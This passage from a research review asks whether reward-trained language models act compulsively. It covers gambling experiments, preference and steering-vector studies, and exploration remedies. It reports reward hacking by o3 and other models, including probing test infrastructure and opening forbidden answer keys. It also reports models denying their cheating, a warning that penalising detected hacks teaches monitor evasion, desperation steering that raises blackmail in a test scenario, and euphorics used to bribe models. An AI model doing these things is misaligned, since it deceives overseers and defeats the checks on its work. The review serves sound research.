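Most hacking rates fell, some greatly, when models were told not to hack, so much of this hacking is not strongly compulsive. But the prompt seldom eliminated it, and Opus 4.6 hacked more on computer-use tasks when given this instruction. Kouremetis found the same kind of increase in four of the 22 models, though each of the four made only 23 attempts under each prompt, so one or two chance results could have produced some of the increases. As the prompts became harsher, cheating also shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Pursuit of a passing score would explain that shift, unlike a fixed habit of searching the web.

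In one task, METR told o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack, and ran 20 attempts with each instruction. The instructions had almost no effect, and o3 still planned a hack in most attempts.

The wording may explain part of the difference. The looser prompts in *ImpossibleBench* also forbade changing the tests, yet o3 hacked more than 85 per cent of the time under them. The strictest prompt also told the model to stop and explain the problem if it found a faulty test, which gave it an acceptable way to end the task. In a separate experiment on bug repair, Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by flagging it for human review. GPT-5's hacking rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12. An agent set on a passing score would not flag a task, because a flagged task does not pass. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

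### Does it stop when it no longer pays?

The experiment by Højmark and colleagues comes close to a devaluation test, although it was not designed as one. They changed what a model believed graders would reward and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. The late o3 snapshots adapted readily, as a goal-directed rat does when food loses its value. A compulsive model would have behaved as before, with a grader gap near zero. Strong reward-seeking of this kind is therefore evidence against compulsion, though it may be more dangerous than a habit.

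However, the belief came from documents rather than from experience of losing reward. A stricter experiment would let a model learn to hack, change the checking program so that the hack earned no reward, and then continue training on tasks the model could still solve honestly. If it couldn't find honest solutions, it would unlearn the hack slowly, as in the example of the skipped tests.

Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects may reduce measured hacking without stopping the model from pursuing the proxy. METR warns that this training can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses, and cites work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI among its evidence.

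Comparing an agent's choices with its own judgements gives a more troubling result. After o3 had planned the graphics-processor hack, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. The boat in CoastRunners could not tell what its designers intended, but o3 could tell what the user intended and hacked anyway. This resembles cases in which people pursue something they do not endorse. It does not show the actor-critic mismatch described earlier, because o3 was judging what the user wanted, not which action would bring the most reward, and may still have chosen the action it rated highest for itself.

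Asking models about their actions is also a limited way to measure them. Most of the five models that the UK AI Security Institute caught cheating did not admit it when asked. Their denials could reflect poor knowledge of their own behaviour or an answer that training had rewarded. In either case, the denials would not show how the models rated the alternatives.

A visible scoring function is the obvious cue to test, since o3 hacked far more often on the tasks where it could see one. A controlled experiment would use the same tasks with and without the scoring function in view, and make the function impossible to exploit. If a model kept trying to exploit it after long training in which only honest work was rewarded, its behaviour would look much more like that of an animal approaching a lever that no longer brings food.

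## Do language models behave like gamblers or addicts when tested?

In experiments, language models have bet again to recover losses and returned repeatedly to one rewarding option, as gamblers and addicts do. To judge whether this behavior is compulsive, we need to know what the models gave up by persisting and whether better information or a different prompt would have stopped them.

### A slot machine that keeps ten cents of every dollar

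In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models $100 of imaginary money and a slot machine. Each bet had a 30 per cent chance of paying three times the stake, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average (0.3 × $3). The models could stop at any point, and they would have kept the most money, on average, by never betting.

Each model played 1,600 games with a fixed bet of $10 and 1,600 in which it chose its own bet, from $5 up to its whole balance.

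| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, own stakes | Average loss, own stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $52 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.4% | 72.3% | $60 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.0% | 5.4% | $17 |

Arithmetic explains part of this contrast. A player who bets $10 at a time must lose at least ten times to go bankrupt, and games with $10 bets lasted between two and nine rounds on average. Lee and colleagues therefore ran more games in which they capped the stake a model could choose at the amount of the fixed stake. They tested three models at four limits between $10 and $70, using their most elaborate prompt. In all 12 comparisons, the models went bankrupt more often when they chose their own stakes, although chance could explain two of the differences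 at the $10 limit.

An experiment on the Llama model suggests why. The model went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games when its stake was fixed at $70, in 5 per cent when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and in 85 per cent when it could revise the stake every round, even though its average stake was then less than half the size. In games where it lost a bet, it bet again after the first loss 18 per cent of the time with the fixed stake, and every time when it could revise the stake.

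Lee and colleagues conclude that bankruptcy came from betting again after a loss, and the figures support this. But the choice after a loss differed between conditions. A player who has lost $70 of $100 at a fixed stake can only bet the remaining $30 or leave. If the player can bet less, they can always afford another round, so continuing looks less drastic each time.

The models' explanations also contained signs of loss-chasing. Phrases about winning back money became more common with free stakes in five of the six models. But in 320 of Gemini's 769 bankrupt games with free stakes, it lost everything on its opening bet, when it had no earlier losses to chase.

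### What a target does

In a second task, the models chose among three risky investments and a safe option that ended the game. Each risky investment lost 10 per cent on average, but some had more variable results than others. Some prompts told the model to set its own target and base its decisions on it. Across the six models, these prompts raised the average bankruptcy rate from 18.7 to 35.7 per cent. Nearly all of the increase came from the four commercial models. Llama's rate rose by about four percentage points, and Gemma's hardly changed.

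A large bet can be sensible when a player has a target to reach. Suppose a player has to turn $100 into $300 on the slot machine. Betting it all at once succeeds 30 per cent of the time, while betting $10 at a time succeeds only about 8 per cent. Going bankrupt in pursuit of such a target is therefore poor evidence of irrationality.

The models' tendency to raise their targets during play is harder to explain this way. By a strict count, the commercial models did so in 29 to 37 per cent of games with a target prompt. Some of these changes may have been sensible responses to a loss or a win. But even when Lee and colleagues counted only increases made after the model had reached its target, target prompts produced more of them in all four commercial models. A model that reaches its $200 target and then raises it to $400 is behaving much like a gambler who cannot leave while ahead.

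### Bad at odds, or following the prompt?

The basic slot-machine prompt did not give the odds. Lee and colleagues added as many as five pieces of text: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint that the machine might have a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. Among prompts with the same number of additions, bankruptcy rates were about five to eight percentage points lower for those that gave both the payout and the chance of winning. Not knowing the odds therefore explains little of the gambling, although a model that knew them still had to work out that it would lose money on average.

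In another experiment, Lee and colleagues told the models that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was the best choice. With stakes of up to $70, this cut Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 32 to 2 per cent, Gemma's from 15 to zero and Llama's from 82 to 47. The result suggests that Gemini and Gemma either had not identified the best strategy or had not inferred that the user wanted it. Compulsion is most plausible in Llama, but Llama is also a small model that may follow instructions poorly in general. Testing it with an equally plain instruction in a task without gambling would help to distinguish between these explanations.

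The prompt greatly affected how often the models went bankrupt. In the same experiment, neither GPT model went bankrupt, even without the warning. With the most elaborate prompt and the same $70 limit, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in 40 per cent of games and GPT-4.1-mini in 56 per cent. Gemini went bankrupt in 21 per cent of games when the prompt included an example of a cautious player, and in 52 per cent when the example player kept raising the stakes. A mistake in the balances made the second example look somewhat more profitable than it should have, so imitation may not account for the whole difference.

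These results come from the paper's current version, which is more careful than an earlier one. The earlier version's behavioural results came from four models. Its basic prompt stated the odds and asked for rational decisions, and its goal prompt set a $200 target instead of letting the model choose one. It concluded that AI systems had developed human-like addiction mechanisms "at the neural level". The current version uses "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour, and it calls the evidence from reading risk in the models' internal states correlational. It also reports that a model wagers different amounts when a pattern derived from its own betting is added to its internal activity. This shows that the pattern influences betting, but it does not show craving.

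Winning or losing imaginary dollars did not change the models' weights, so the dollars were not a reward in the training sense. The casino setting may also have led the models to imitate gamblers in their training text.

### Measuring what models prefer

The gambling experiments did not measure whether the models preferred playing to stopping. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, measured the preferences of 56 models for its study *AI Wellbeing*. The study concerns functional wellbeing, meaning how far a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, whether or not it feels anything.

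Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, sets out the procedure and argues that such tests do not separate pleasure from mere preference or role-play. The researchers showed a model two conversations, formatted as though it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They then fitted a score to each experience. The score has an average μ and a spread σ, and in the standard form of this kind of model, the chance of choosing A over B is

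P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ converts the difference into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose A about 76 per cent of the time. Choices that fit such scores are consistent with one another, but this does not show that anything feels good to the model.

The researchers also asked models to rate their happiness after a conversation from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, these ratings correlated with the scores from paired choices at 0.47 on average, and the correlation was stronger in more capable models. To measure behavior, they gave models a tool that ended the conversation. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, models used this stop button significantly more in conversations with very low scores.

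For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring category was positive personal reflection, such as a user sharing that they got into medical school. Attempts to make the model break its safety rules scored lowest, below conversations with users in crisis. Developers train models to refuse such attempts, so the low score might directly reflect that training.

### Inputs built to be chosen

The Center for AI Safety then searched for inputs, which it calls euphorics, that models would prefer as strongly as possible. To make an image, the researchers started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to raise the model's preference score. For one Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the score began at about −2, passed the best natural image's score after about 75 steps, and settled near +4.5. The finished images look like static to people, but models describe them as kittens, pandas or smiling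 faces. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to produce text, which tended to describe warm sunlight, fresh bread and good company.

The models ranked these images above at least 97 per cent of a list of 644 written descriptions, which included a cure for cancer. The images also raised the models' happiness ratings from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, although the researchers had optimised them only for paired choices. This suggests the two measures have something in common. An image made for one model had little or no effect on another.

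The closest thing to a test for addiction was a game with four options that looked alike. Each delivered a different kind of image: euphoric, pleasant natural, unpleasant natural, and optimised to be disliked. A model had to try each option once before choosing freely. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that over 100 rounds, three Qwen models chose the euphoric option 61, 82 and 78 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

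Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, describes this as "human-like levels of addiction", which goes too far. Richard Ren, one of the researchers, told Gioino that the optimisation relied only on asking whether the model preferred A or B. If an image has been optimised to be preferred, a model that finds it behind an unmarked option should keep choosing that option. The experiment shows that the preference carries over from comparing images to learning where to find them, but it does not show compulsion, because the models gave up nothing by choosing the euphoric option and the images never lost their appeal.

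The experiment would need only small changes to test for compulsion. Once a model had settled on the euphoric option, the researchers could replace that option's images with ordinary noise and see how long the model kept choosing it. They could also offer points in a separate task for choosing another option, and raise the number until the model rated that choice higher, to see whether it switched.

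An experiment on compliance came closer to giving the reward a downside. Gioino reports that models became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse if they were promised more euphorics. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports a small effect, usually no more than ten percentage points and in most cases less than five. A person who bends a rule for money is responding to an incentive, but not necessarily compulsively. The result is still a safety concern, because someone could use euphorics to bribe a model.

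Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, raised a different doubt with Gioino. Apparent expressions of feeling may be the system's own, or the system may be "playing a character" by representing what a helpful assistant would feel. The strange images do not rule out the second possibility, because a model that sees kittens in the static will choose the static if the character it plays likes kittens. Repeated choice alone therefore cannot show whether the preference belongs to the character or to the system behind it.

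### Knowing which button to press

The wellbeing study's models chose what they had rated highly, but a model may also work out which action is best and then take another. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found this in Google's Gemma 2 models. The models were given bandit problems, in which each of several buttons gives rewards that vary around its own average, and had 50 presses to earn as much as they could.

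The language models settled on a choice too early. Given ten buttons, the models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried about 65 per cent of them, and the model with 2 billion tried 40 per cent. They did nearly all of this exploring in the first ten presses. The smallest model also tended to copy the most frequent action in its recent history, even when that action earned little reward. After many repetitions, it chose the repeated action 96 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the largest model.

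To see whether the largest model knew better, Schmied and colleagues asked it to use a standard method called the upper confidence bound. In its common form, this gives each button the score

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose a player has pressed red eight times for an average of 0.5 and blue once for 0.3. Red scores about 1.24 and blue about 2.40, so the player should try blue again. A button the player has never pressed gets an unlimited bonus, so the player should try it before any of the others.

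The model's calculations identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. Yet after correct calculations, it chose the best button in 21 per cent of cases and took the greedy action, the highest-scoring button among those already tried, in 58 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64 per cent.) So the model mostly chose a button it had already tried, even after calculating that it should press a new one.

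This is the clearest case of a language model acting against its own assessment, but it made that assessment with a method the researchers had told it to use. The model may have treated the calculation and the choice of button as separate exercises. When the researchers made the largest model try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as the upper-confidence-bound method. A model captured by one button would probably have returned to it even after seeing that others gave higher rewards.

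Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement, which reduced the reward both lost relative to the best possible play. The smallest model tried fewer buttons after 10,000 updates, but after 30,000 it tried about 12 percentage points more of them than before training. Its tendency to copy an action that had appeared no more than ten times in its history fell from 70 to 35 per cent, although it still often copied actions that had been repeated many times. An extra reward for each untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50 to 70 per cent.

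Reward training thus increased exploration here, but in most of the mathematics experiments it reduced the variety of answers. The difference probably arises because each button press received credit for the rewards that followed it in the game, so finding a good button early was rewarded many times. A mathematics model gets no reward for trying an unfamiliar method unless that attempt succeeds. Schmied and colleagues measured the gap between calculation and choice in detail only in the largest model, which they did not train, so their figures do not show how much reinforcement narrows it.

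Larger and newer models can also be greedy. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) asked models including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to find the lowest point of an unknown function by proposing points and seeing the results. A model often followed a nearly straight path and either reached a good answer quickly or got stuck going in a poor direction.

### Eating past the point of fullness

Some quantities, such as body temperature and blood sugar, are best kept within limits. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can maintain this kind of balance or become runaway maximisers. The abstract of a later version lists tasks with one target to maintain, tasks with several, and tasks that require balancing quantities that can grow without limit.

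For example, suppose an agent should keep its food level at 10, and at each step it loses one point for every unit above or below that. An agent that starts at 10 and adds a unit per step loses 1 point, then 2, then 3. In a task with two goods that have diminishing returns, the score might be √a + √b, where a and b are the amounts of each good. Fifty units of each give about 14.1, but 100 units of one and none of the other give only 10. In both tasks, an agent that maximises a single quantity scores lower than it could.

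Models nevertheless drifted into maximising one quantity. They failed at different points in a run, but their behaviour afterwards tended to follow familiar patterns. This study is the closest of those described here to a devaluation test, because food loses its value once the agent has enough, as it does for a rat that has eaten its fill. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, a language model can receive a prompt that describes this change.

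Copying past actions is a simpler explanation than compulsion. If the model's history contains 20 steps of eating, the most obvious continuation is a twenty-first, just as the smallest Gemma model kept choosing the same button. An experimenter could test this by showing the model the same food level with a history of mixed actions. If it then stopped eating, the repetition would have been the cause.

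### Which tests the studies ran

The table shows which of the four compulsion tests described earlier each study ran, and whether the study compared models before and after reinforcement training. "Partly" means the study included some elements of the test but lacked a necessary control.

| Study | Devaluation | Cost above break-even | Choice against own ratings | Cue without reward | Before and after reinforcement |
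|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Functional wellbeing | No | No | No | No | No |
| Bandits | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, in the two smaller models |
| Keeping a balance | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |

The gambling study is rated "partly" for cost because every bet lost money on average, but the study did not establish what the models were trying to gain. The balance tasks penalized excess but did not rule out copying.

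None of the studies shows that training on reward makes a model gamble or seek euphorics. Researchers could test this by giving the slot machine task, with the same prompts, to snapshots of one model from before, during and after its reinforcement training. If only the later snapshots kept betting after being told that stopping was best, and they still followed equally clear instructions in other tasks, the training would be a likely cause.

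## Do language models have separate states for wanting and liking?

A model that keeps choosing one option may want that option, like its outcome, or both. Its choices look the same in each case, so several research groups have looked inside the network.

As a language model processes a token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that accompany a particular state. To find a pattern for fear, they might average the activations over frightening stories and subtract the average over other stories. The result is a vector, a list of numbers of the same length. Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs:

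h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activations at one layer, v is the vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α steers the model in the opposite direction. If steering changes what the model does, the vector probably plays a causal role in its behavior.

Rats without dopamine stop pursuing food but still react normally to its taste. Similar evidence in a language model would be two vectors with largely separate effects, one that changes what the model chooses and another that changes how it responds to what it gets.

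### A vector that controls choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a vector that changes a model's choices. They had two models choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. From these choices they estimated a score for every task, then fitted a weighted sum of the model's activations to predict the scores. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. They call the vector of these weights the preference vector.

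Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma by adding the vector to the words of one task and subtracting it from the words of the other. The chance that Gemma chose a given task ranged from about 1 to 99 per cent, depending on the strength and sign of the steering. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Steering had no comparable effect on Qwen, although the vector predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen may respond differently to steering because it uses only some parts of its network for each token. It's also possible that the vector reflects Qwen's preferences without helping to produce them.

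Even in the model where steering worked, choices may not normally depend on this vector. Williams points out that removing it left natural choices essentially unchanged.

Harmless tasks scored higher on the vector than harmful ones when Gemma acted as an ordinary assistant, and the order reversed when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. A preference should change in this way, unlike a plain description of the task. But the vector also separated true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than wanting, such as whether a response suits the character the model is playing.

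Choosing an option is different from working for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as policies or lives saved in different countries. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to them predicted 94 per cent of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from near the top or the bottom of its own ranking.

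Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the entries written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. The prize did have some effect, because their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful. The outcomes were hypothetical, so the models may have had no reason to expect them. Still, a consistent ranking is poor evidence of the kind of wanting that made Olds's rats cross an electrified grid.

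### What reward changed in a maze of emojis

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, studied what reward does inside a model when nothing in the task is good or bad in itself. They trained several models, including a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, to walk through a maze of emojis. The model received a reward for stepping onto a ruler, a penalty for a card index, and a very small penalty for a receipt. It read a description of the neighbouring squares and answered with a compass direction.

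After training, Han and colleagues averaged the activations for moves that ended on a ruler and subtracted the average for all other moves. They did the same for the card index. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, which suggests a single axis with reward at one end and punishment at the other. The subtraction could produce some of this opposition by itself, because the moves subtracted to make each vector include those used to make the other. But the vectors remained opposed when they subtracted only the average for receipts.

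A replication on Hugging Face, *functional wellbeing*, reports the cosine between the vectors, which is −1 for exact opposites and 0 for unrelated directions. The cosine was −0.54 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, −0.86 in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and +0.09 in a Llama model that did not master the maze. The vectors therefore seem to become opposed only when a model learns the task, though this comparison includes only three models.

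Han and colleagues then steered models on tasks unrelated to the maze. Steering towards punishment had four effects:

- The models described their own state more negatively.
- They became less confident that their answers were correct.
- They refused more requests.
- They kept interrupting sound reasoning to doubt it and start again.

Steering towards reward had the opposite effects. Without steering, activations were closer to the reward end for correct answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions than for incorrect ones.

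The vectors from the trained models also worked on models that had never seen the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that the axis already existed and that training linked the maze to it. Most of the effects persisted when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples, so reinforcement learning is not the only kind of training that uses the axis.

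The researchers call this estimate of how well things are going for the model, relative to its goals, a functional welfare axis. It is a candidate for liking because it responds to outcomes. Williams notes that the researchers took one set of readings just after telling the model whether it had solved a mathematics problem correctly. But the axis also affects what the model does next, since a model with low confidence in its reasoning abandons its current approach.

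### Being on the right track

An estimate of how well things are going is not necessarily a reaction to a reward. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) found a similar direction in Qwen3-8B using written games in which a player has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash". The study compared the model's activations just before and just after the player's text satisfied the rule. On competition mathematics problems, the model's position along this direction dropped sharply just before it changed course with a phrase such as "Wait". Steering the model up this direction made it persist, and steering it down made it backtrack.

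Jiang and colleagues also trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word. The preferred word had the highest value among the options in 21 per cent of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36.2 per cent afterwards. Training a preference also made the model more confident in an unrelated task. A copy that used its preferred word to name variables in a program wrote fewer comments, as the original model did when the researchers steered it upwards.

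However, raising the value of an option in the user's list did not make the model pick it more often. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that the axis represents the model's confidence in its own course, not how desirable an option is. In reinforcement learning terms, the axis resembles a critic's estimate, which is a poor match for liking.

### Desperation and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using short stories in which a character feels each emotion. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering the model towards desperation raised its rate of reward hacking from 5 to 70 per cent and its rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 22 to 72 per cent. The steering changed neither the task nor the reward for completing it.

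A state such as desperation can drive behaviour, but that does not make it a general bad feeling. Williams reports that steering towards either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail. Desperation might make a model cheat because the stories it learned from describe desperate people taking drastic steps.

The effect may not carry over to other models. Jhaveri and colleagues tried steering Gemma-3-27B towards desperation in situations where it could break rules. Rule-breaking fell by 4 percentage points, about the same as with a random vector. Their steering was weak, so this is only slight evidence against a causal role.

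### Two meaningless zones

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether a good or bad internal state affects a later choice. They built a steering vector from passages describing states such as contentment and relief, minus passages describing states such as dread and frustration. A model then "visited" two zones with arbitrary names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and wrote a few sentences about every visit. They applied the vector only during visits to one of the zones, then switched it off and asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

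Models tended to choose the zone where they had received positive steering and avoid the one where they had received negative steering. This could simply be because steering changed what they wrote. One model described a negatively steered zone as "downright terrifying", and anyone reading that would choose the other zone.

Berg and Kaiser therefore had the models write all the descriptions without steering. They then fed the same text back and steered only while the model processed the passages about one zone. A language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and consults them when it produces later ones. The visible words were identical in every condition, and only these stored results differed. The researchers measured

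m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

A difference of 1 in m multiplies the odds of choosing the steered zone by about 2.7. In five of seven models, m rose with more positive steering and fell with more negative steering. The other two, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, showed no robust effect. When the researchers asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in all five, so steering had not merely made the models more likely to name one zone whatever the question.

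Steering seems to have given the zone a good or bad value that the model applied to everyone, not just itself. When Berg and Kaiser rewrote the passages so that someone called Maya visited the zones, steering during her visits shifted the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits. It also shifted the model's predictions about a third person who had never been to either zone.

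Berg and Kaiser also compared OLMo-2-32B at four stages of training. The effect was nearly absent in the base model and small after supervised fine-tuning. It emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one. The vector hardly changed between stages, so training probably taught the model to act on a distinction it already represented. The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers that pass a program's check. It slightly weakened the effect, so it was not the source.

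### When a model can steer itself

An agent that sought good internal states for their own sake might produce them directly instead of doing its task, as in the earlier wireheading example. Berg and Kaiser tested whether OLMo-2-32B would do this by giving it two tools. One applied an unexplained "adjustment" to its next response, and the other removed any adjustment. The adjustment was positive, negative or random steering. The model first wrote two responses under the adjustment, then had eight opportunities to use the tools.

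The model did not seek the positive state. It applied the adjustment at the first opportunity in 13.5 per cent of conversations after full-strength positive steering, and in 10 per cent of conversations with no prior steering. The difference could easily be due to chance. The model still rarely used the tool in later rounds.

When the researchers imposed negative steering, the model removed it in about 35 per cent of rounds at full strength and about 21 per cent at half strength. It removed random steering in about 7 per cent of rounds and positive steering in 4 to 5 per cent. In one conversation, the model wrote that it had no personal experiences and called the removal tool in the same turn.

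These results are evidence against simple wireheading in this model. Olds's rats pressed a lever thousands of times for electrical brain stimulation, while OLMo had a comparable option and rarely used it. But the vector came from stories about human contentment, and nobody has shown that it corresponds to anything rewarded in training. The model also had only two responses in which to learn what the adjustment did.

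The removals are also hard to interpret. The model had seen its own gloomy text before deciding, so it might have called the tool because the conversation appeared to be going wrong. Berg and Kaiser did not repeat their identical-text control in this experiment.

### Valence, preference or a part in a story?

Williams's critique concerns functional valence, a state that plays the causal role of feeling good or bad, whether or not the model feels anything. It examines the maze experiment, the emotion vectors and the wellbeing study. All three identify internal states that vary with circumstances, but those states could be preferences or judgements rather than valence. A chess player can calmly recognise a winning position, and an actor can keep track of a character's pain without being hurt.

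Williams distinguishes valence from these alternatives by looking for its usual effects. Pleasure motivates an agent to continue or repeat what it is doing, and pain motivates it to stop. Both can also lead it to act on the feeling itself, as when someone takes a painkiller for a headache. None of the three studies tested this. Berg and Kaiser's removal tool comes close to such a test, but Williams would require fixed text between the exposure and the decision, so that the model could not infer its state from its own words.

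Williams also asks whether the states belong to the model. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude used the same emotion vectors for itself, the user and characters in a story. This does not rule out valence, because people probably use some of the same mechanisms for their own emotions and other people's. But we would also expect this result if the vectors represented beliefs about emotions, and the results with Maya also suggest that they do.

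Finally, the model in the maze experiment never received the reward as input, so it could learn the maze without any internal signal for reward. Han and colleagues found an axis that training had linked to rewarded moves, but they did not show that activity along this axis contributes to learning.

Williams proposes a direct test of this. A model never trained on the maze would explore it, and the experimenters would steer the model along the axis after each move instead of giving it a reward. If the model learned to seek rulers and kept doing so after the steering stopped, the axis would be working as an internal reward signal.

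### Is a state real if it predicts behaviour?

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* replies to other critics, who argue that developers can train a model to pass or fail any measure of welfare. Jhaveri and colleagues answer that a functional state exists only insofar as it explains behaviour. They propose three tests:

- Several independent measures should move together.
- The state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it.
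- If training appears to change the state, the trained model should still differ from the original when both continue the same conversation.

In experiments with Gemma-3-27B, the model broke rules in 65 per cent of situations after being told seven times that its answers were wrong, compared with 49 per cent after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from the model opening a forbidden answer key. Internal measures of frustration and desperation helped predict rule-breaking, with each standard deviation increase associated with about 31 per cent higher odds.

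The results only partly passed the first two tests. All the measures moved towards distress, but the worst setting differed between measures, and rejection did not make the model worse at an unrelated arithmetic task. The fine-tuned models passed the third test.

This reply justifies studying such states to predict when a model will cheat. It does not answer Williams's question about what kind of states they are, because a preference or a role can predict behaviour just as well as a feeling. A frustrated model might open the answer key because it wants the answer more, because failure has become more unpleasant, or because it is playing a frustrated character who would open it.

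### An experiment that could pull them apart

There is some evidence of states that drive choice, mainly from steering in Gemma and from the zones. Evidence of states that register outcomes is weaker, because the best candidates could also be signals of confidence. No study has separated the two.

The closest hint of separate states comes from comparing two experiments. Raising the preference vector on an option made Gemma choose it, while raising the value axis on an option did not make Qwen3-8B choose it. Both results would be expected if only the preference vector drove choice. But the experiments used different models, and the preference vector also failed to control choices in the larger Qwen model.

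A better experiment would test both kinds of vector in one model. Suppose the model can open either of two doors, each leading to a different kind of conversation. To measure wanting, the experimenters record which door it chooses and how many tedious sums it will do to open it. To measure liking, they present one of the conversations regardless of which door the model chose, much as the taste test puts sugar in a rat's mouth. Before the next choice, they ask the model to complete an unrelated, ambiguous sentence. People and animals in a good mood tend to interpret ambiguity favourably, and Williams suggests using this as a test for language models.

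The experimenters would apply each vector at two different moments, keeping the visible text the same. If wanting and liking are separate, the results should look like this:

| Vector | Applied to a door's name before the choice | Applied to the conversation as it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | Chooses that door more and does more sums for it | Completes the sentence as before |
| Outcome vector | Chooses and works as before | Completes the sentence more favourably |

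The two vectors must not overlap. If their cosine similarity is 0.3, steering by 10 units along one also moves the model's activations 3 units along the other, so the experimenters would first have to subtract the shared part. They would also need random vectors of the same size as a control. If both vectors still changed both measures, a single state might underlie both wanting and liking in that model.

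Running the same experiment on snapshots of the model from before and after reward training could test for something like addiction. If the model did more sums to get a conversation after training, but its sentence completions stayed the same, its wanting would have grown but its liking would not, as happened with the drinkers in Robinson and Berridge's review.

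## Which changes to training keep exploration alive?

A model can learn from a good answer only if it still produces that answer during training. To keep rare answers among the samples, developers can change the training objective, how each update treats rare tokens, what earns reward, or where the sampled answers come from. Most of these remedies raise policy entropy, but entropy also rises when a model writes more nonsense. A remedy is useful if the model keeps or regains alternative correct answers, which pass@k and counts of distinct solution methods measure better than entropy does.

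### Entropy bonuses

The oldest remedy adds the policy's entropy H to the objective, so that training maximises

average reward + βH

Ronald Williams and Jing Peng used a bonus of this kind in 1991. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, developed mainly for games and robots, also counts the entropy of future steps as part of the return.

For a single choice, the best policy under this objective gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/β). The same formula applies to a KL penalty with a reference policy that treats all actions alike. It also shows why the bonus is hard to tune for language models. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and all the others earn 0. With two actions and a β of 0.1, the best policy takes the good action 99.995 per cent of the time. A language model may choose among 100,000 tokens. With the same β, the good token is 22,000 times as likely as any one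 alternative, but there are 99,999 alternatives, so the best policy picks it only 18 per cent of the time. Halving β raises this to 99.98 per cent. Even then, about one in five 1,000-token answers would contain a random token.

In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a fixed β of 0.01. After about 400 steps, entropy surged and the answers became much longer. The model solved 50.1 per cent of AIME 2024 problems within 32 attempts, compared with 59.8 per cent after plain GRPO. The exact figures may be unreliable, because the same model apparently solved fewer problems in 16 attempts than in 8, which is impossible if both results come from the same set of answers.

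*Reasoning with Exploration* uses entropy differently. It adds a term to each token's advantage A:

A′ = A + min(αH, |A|/κ)

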